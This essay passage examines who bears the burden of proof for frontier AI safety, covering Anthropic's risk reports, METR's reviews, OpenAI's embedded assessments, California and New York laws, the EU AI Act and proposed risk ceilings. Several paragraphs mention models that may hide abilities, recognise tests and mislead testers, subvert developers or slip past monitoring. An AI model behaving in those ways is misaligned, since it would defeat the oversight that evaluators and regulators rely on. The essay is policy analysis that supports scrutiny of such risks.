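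A safety case also presupposes an acceptable level of risk. Aviation regulators require any failure that would destroy an airliner to be "extremely improbable", which they interpret as about one in a billion per flight hour. Engineers can then judge whether the evidence on each component meets that standard. No comparable figure exists for AI, so a company can complete a safety case without saying how safe the model needs to be.

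Anthropic's August report has much of the structure of a safety case. Its argument about misalignment consists of eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities and that severe misalignment is very unlikely to run through a model's behaviour without Anthropic's knowledge. Other claims concern whether monitoring and security would limit the damage if a model were misaligned.

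Anthropic gives four lines of evidence for the claim about unknown severe misalignment: experience with earlier models, experience with deliberately adversarial training, a review of how it trained these models, and tests of the models themselves. If each had a 20% chance of missing a badly misaligned model, and they failed independently, all four would miss it only 0.16% of the time. But they might not fail independently, because a model that could recognise tests might mislead the testers, and if earlier models had done so too, the experience with them would be falsely reassuring. Anthropic lists undetected awareness of tests among the report's limitations.

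The report states most of its conclusions in words such as "unlikely" and "low". Suppose that together they imply a 0.06% chance of a catastrophe costing $100 trillion. Holding back the model would be worthwhile at a cost of $10 billion, where the threshold p* is 0.01%, but not at $100 billion, where p* is 0.1%. The risk could be called "low" in both cases, so the safety case does not settle the decision until someone chooses the limit.

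### When nobody knows how to write one

In 2024 Joshua Clymer and three colleagues sorted the arguments for an AI safety case into four kinds. A developer can argue that the model cannot cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it, that it is trustworthy even though it could cause one, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. The first argument gets weaker as models become more capable. Controls become less reliable if the model understands them better than their builders do. The other two arguments require showing that a very capable system is trustworthy, and researchers have no agreed method for doing that.

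Opponents of a strict duty therefore object that it would amount to a ban on much more capable systems. If developers must prove safety beyond reasonable doubt and nobody knows what such a proof would look like, no developer could meet the standard. A vague duty could instead produce thousands of pages of paperwork that only large companies can afford and that have little to do with safety.

The objection is correct about a strict duty, but that does not make the duty wrong. If the risk is above p*, waiting until someone can write a convincing case is the right policy. Supporters should then admit that they are proposing a moratorium and justify the harm done by delay. The objection is much weaker against safety cases for limited uses. It is easier to show that a model can safely run for a month on an isolated network than that millions of people can safely use it, so a duty could become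 stricter as use expands, as it did for recombinant DNA.

OpenAI has proposed a weaker requirement than the strict version. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation would be difficult, because AI systems become more complex in unexpected ways as they become more capable. The mandatory part is closer to a burden of production, since developers would have to put their evidence in writing, but the post does not specify how convincing it must be.

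### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The nonprofit METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's arguments, and its findings show how much depends on the exact claim a company has to prove. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated the risk that misaligned models would contribute to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic raised the rating to "low" in its August 2026 report, but noted that the evidence might still support "very low".

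Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's response in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

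These findings are consistent because a catastrophe of this kind requires a model that is capable enough to cause one, misaligned, and able to get past the safeguards. If the chances of these are 1%, 20% and 50%, the overall risk is 0.1%, which many people would call low, even though nobody has ruled out misalignment. If the next model has a 50% chance of being capable enough and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 5%.

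Anthropic roughly met the burden of proof, at least in METR's judgment, if it had to show that the current risk is low, but not if it had to show that its models are not misaligned. The first standard is reasonable for a decision about the current models, but it provides little support for the next decision, and METR's data show capabilities rising quickly. A rule that covered only current risk could let a company proceed each time until it could no longer argue that limited capabilities kept the risk low, with no other argument ready.

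METR, an outside reviewer, found a similar problem with Anthropic's argument about AI that automates research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, on the February 2026 report, concluded that the section did not adequately support its rating of "very low". For the August report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic and METR thus looked at much the same evidence and disagreed about whether the warning should already have been triggered.

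METR's reviews could not stop Anthropic from using a model. The October review appeared three months after the date the August report applied to. Jurkovic and her colleagues described the review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but this does not seem to have softened the review, since Anthropic made no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions. Still, needing the company's permission to publish weakens a reviewer's position, and readers would not learn of a review that the company had blocked.

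OpenAI's newer arrangement goes further in some respects. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced on 16 November that METR and three other organisations would examine OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the terms. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, will have six people at OpenAI for four months to test four claims. These include the claims that training did not reward models for subverting their developers and that models have not tried to do so during internal use. OpenAI can request redactions to protect confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable.

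This division of work is useful because the company makes claims specific enough for outsiders to refute. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, although Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused. Mowshowitz welcomes the assessments but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. The assessors also can't block a model, so OpenAI still makes the final decision.

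### Four laws and what they require

California came close to giving courts that role. The first draft of Senate Bill 1047, in February 2024, exempted developers from many duties if they could "reasonably exclude" the possibility that a model had a hazardous capability. Under the milder version that the legislature passed in August, developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to take reasonable care and hire auditors every year. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

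"Unreasonable risk" is close to Learned Hand's test for the barge, since both compare a danger with the burden of preventing it. But the bill left most of the burden of persuasion in court with the state, because the attorney general would have had to prove a violation. Developers would have borne a burden of production through their safety plans and audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it selected models by size and cost without considering how people used them, and said smaller models could be just as dangerous.

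Exactly a year later Newsom signed a successor, Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026. The largest developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, report serious incidents to the state, and avoid misleading statements about that risk. The law also protects employees who report problems. It sets no limit on risk and does not forbid the release of a dangerous model. A company can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own commitments, so one that promises little can comply without much effort.

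Singhal thinks such laws reinforce the companies' control over what counts as safe. That is largely true of SB 53, but publication still has some value, because METR and others can criticise a framework only if they can read it. OpenAI (2026) wrote in a May note on its framework for complying with the new laws that some of its internal practices go beyond current legal requirements. If so, much of the present protection depends on promises that the company could withdraw.

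New York's RAISE Act went through a similar change. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 banned large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban and brought the act close to SB 53. The amended act, due to take effect in January 2027, sets up a state office to oversee companies and requires them to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

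The European Union's AI Act puts more of the burden on developers. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations has capabilities that create systemic risk, meaning risk of large-scale harm across society. A developer can contest this presumption but must supply the arguments. Article 55 requires developers of these models to evaluate and test them, assess and mitigate the risks, and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026.

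The act does not define an acceptable risk either. Under a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025, each signatory agrees to define and justify its own criteria for accepting risk, allow a margin for error, and proceed only if the risks are acceptable. Companies that do not sign, such as Meta, must show compliance another way. The code comes closest to the strong precautionary principle, because a developer should not proceed while a risk is unresolved. The developer makes the first judgment. The Commission's AI Office can demand information and challenge that judgment, but nobody yet knows how firmly it will do so.

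OpenAI now says it wants Congress to pass mandatory safety rules based on what models can do. Until then, it supports several California bills, including one on independent safety assessments. Such assessments could change who judges safety, but the assessors would still need a standard to apply.

### Prohibition until there is consensus

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published a much stricter proposal in October 2025. Its Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban on developing AI that outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". More than 100,000 people have signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

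Under the statement, the default is to wait, and anyone who wants to proceed must show both a scientific consensus on safety and public support. No amount of technical evidence can guarantee public support, because people may reject a safe technology for other reasons, as the Saami Council did with SCoPEx. Requiring public support is defensible for a technology that would change everyone's life, but the statement does not specify whose support counts, how to measure it, or how many scientists make a consensus.

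Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines how such a prohibition might end. None of the arms-control and environmental treaties he surveyed set criteria for ending the whole agreement once it had achieved its purpose. Governments could appoint a council of experts, but governments might weigh unemployment or military risks differently from the council, or accept more danger. If the council instead had to judge whether specific technical problems had been solved, its task would be clearer, but solving them might not make AI safe.

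Finke recommends a fixed period of restriction, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing it. The plan includes a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. This would avoid having to define safety at the outset. It would also give companies an incentive to prepare for the end of the period and to lobby whoever sets the conditions. The 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA had a similar plan, but it needed to last only until a meeting a few months later.

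### A ceiling on monthly risk

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has suggested that regulators cap the existential risk from each leading company, for example at 1% a month, with third-party assessors as judges (described in Gan, 2026, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*). A company that stayed at that cap for a year would have an 11% chance of causing a catastrophe, and five such companies together would have a 45% chance if their risks were independent. Kent wanted the same kind of limit for colliders, but a far stricter one, and had objected to a collider whose risk might be as high as 1 in 500 million a year.

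The proposal's rationale for being so permissive is that the alternative would be much worse. In its worked example, full-speed development from automated coding to AI that dominates top human experts takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, an average of nearly 8% a month. The proposal also estimates that a rival would catch up within about a year if the leader stopped, so a stricter ceiling might only change which company causes the catastrophe.

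Gan asks whether regulators could guarantee both the ceiling and a delay of no more than a year. In his scenario, the final model without added protection is about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research has to halve the risk about six times. This takes at least 17 months if a company devotes all its computing power to the research and the research is as productive as he assumes. Development can last 30 months, the original 18 plus the year of delay, so regulators can keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as he assumes, and nobody has measured that productivity.

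If productivity is somewhat above that minimum, a company could do safety research first and then develop its models along the original path, using the greater computing power available by then. At the lowest productivity that lets the company keep both promises this way, the chance of catastrophe is 8% and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. These results show how delay and safety research interact, but Gan takes the main inputs from the AI Futures Project's judgments, so anyone who rejects those judgments has no reason to accept the results.

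Someone who thinks the risk is 0.001% a month could accept the ceiling in principle, because they would expect it never to restrict anyone. The dispute would then be over the assessors' estimates. If one assessor put a company's risk at 0.1% a month and another put it at 5%, the regulator would still have to decide who bears the burden of proof. If the company had to prove that the true figure was below 1%, development would probably stop. If the assessors had to prove that it was above 1%, the ceiling would probably never apply.

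| Rule or proposal | What someone has to show | Who judges | Default if the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cannot rule out" rule, 2025 | By the company: that a model lacks a dangerous capability | The company | Release with stronger safeguards |
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | By the state: a lack of reasonable care or an unreasonable risk | Courts, with evidence from auditors | Proceed |
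| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | By the state: that a company broke the law or its own framework | Attorney general and courts | Proceed |
| RAISE Act, due in January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 | New York officials and courts | Proceed |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | By the company: that it has assessed and reduced the risks, and under the code that they are acceptable | The company, then the AI Office | Under the code, wait |
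| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | By proponents: scientific consensus and public support | Not specified | Wait |
| Monthly risk ceiling | That risk is below a limit such as 1% | Third-party assessors | Not specified |

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI published a proposal that falls between the company policies and the ceiling. Developers would agree on successive capability thresholds and show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal does not specify the first threshold or the evidence a developer would need to pass it. Shared thresholds would reduce developers' fear of losing to a less careful rival, but the proposal places the burden of proof on developers without yet setting the standard they must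 meet.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and his co-authors call the problem behind all these choices an "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities improve quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. If governments act early, they may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report does not argue for or against particular policies.

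Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that demanding evidence before any regulation can prevent people from collecting it. Companies hold much of the relevant information and have little reason to publish what might lead to restrictions. Casper and his colleagues compare such demands to the tobacco industry's decades of calls for more research into the harms of smoking. They want governments to begin with rules that produce evidence, such as requirements to document models, report incidents and give outside researchers access.

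The comparison with tobacco is partly unfair to AI companies, some of which have published unflattering findings about their own models. But the argument doesn't depend on companies acting in bad faith. Anthropic had a plausible commercial reason to redact much of what METR learned about the acceleration of Anthropic's research, but the redactions still kept that evidence from the public.

The case against early rules is that they are hard to correct. Lawmakers chose the amount of computing power used in training as a sign of danger because it is easy to measure. Bengio and his co-authors report that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training, so a threshold based on training compute alone can miss a dangerous model and burden a harmless one. Safety tests can also become outdated. Models now distinguish tests from real use more often, and a law that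 required a particular test could oblige companies to keep passing it after it stopped measuring anything useful.

This is a good argument against writing technical details into statutes and for giving rules an expiry date. It is weaker against a duty to disclose evidence, because a poor reporting rule wastes some money and staff time but does less harm than a poor ban, which can halt valuable work for years. Casper and his colleagues mostly ask for a burden of production, so one can accept their position and still demand strong evidence before a government restricts development.

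Even a small chance of better evidence can justify such a duty. By the earlier formula for the value of waiting, if holding back a model would cost $10 billion and the risk is close to p*, a conclusive study would be worth almost $10 billion. A reporting rule that costs $10 million would pay for itself if it had a 1-in-1,000 chance of settling the question in time.
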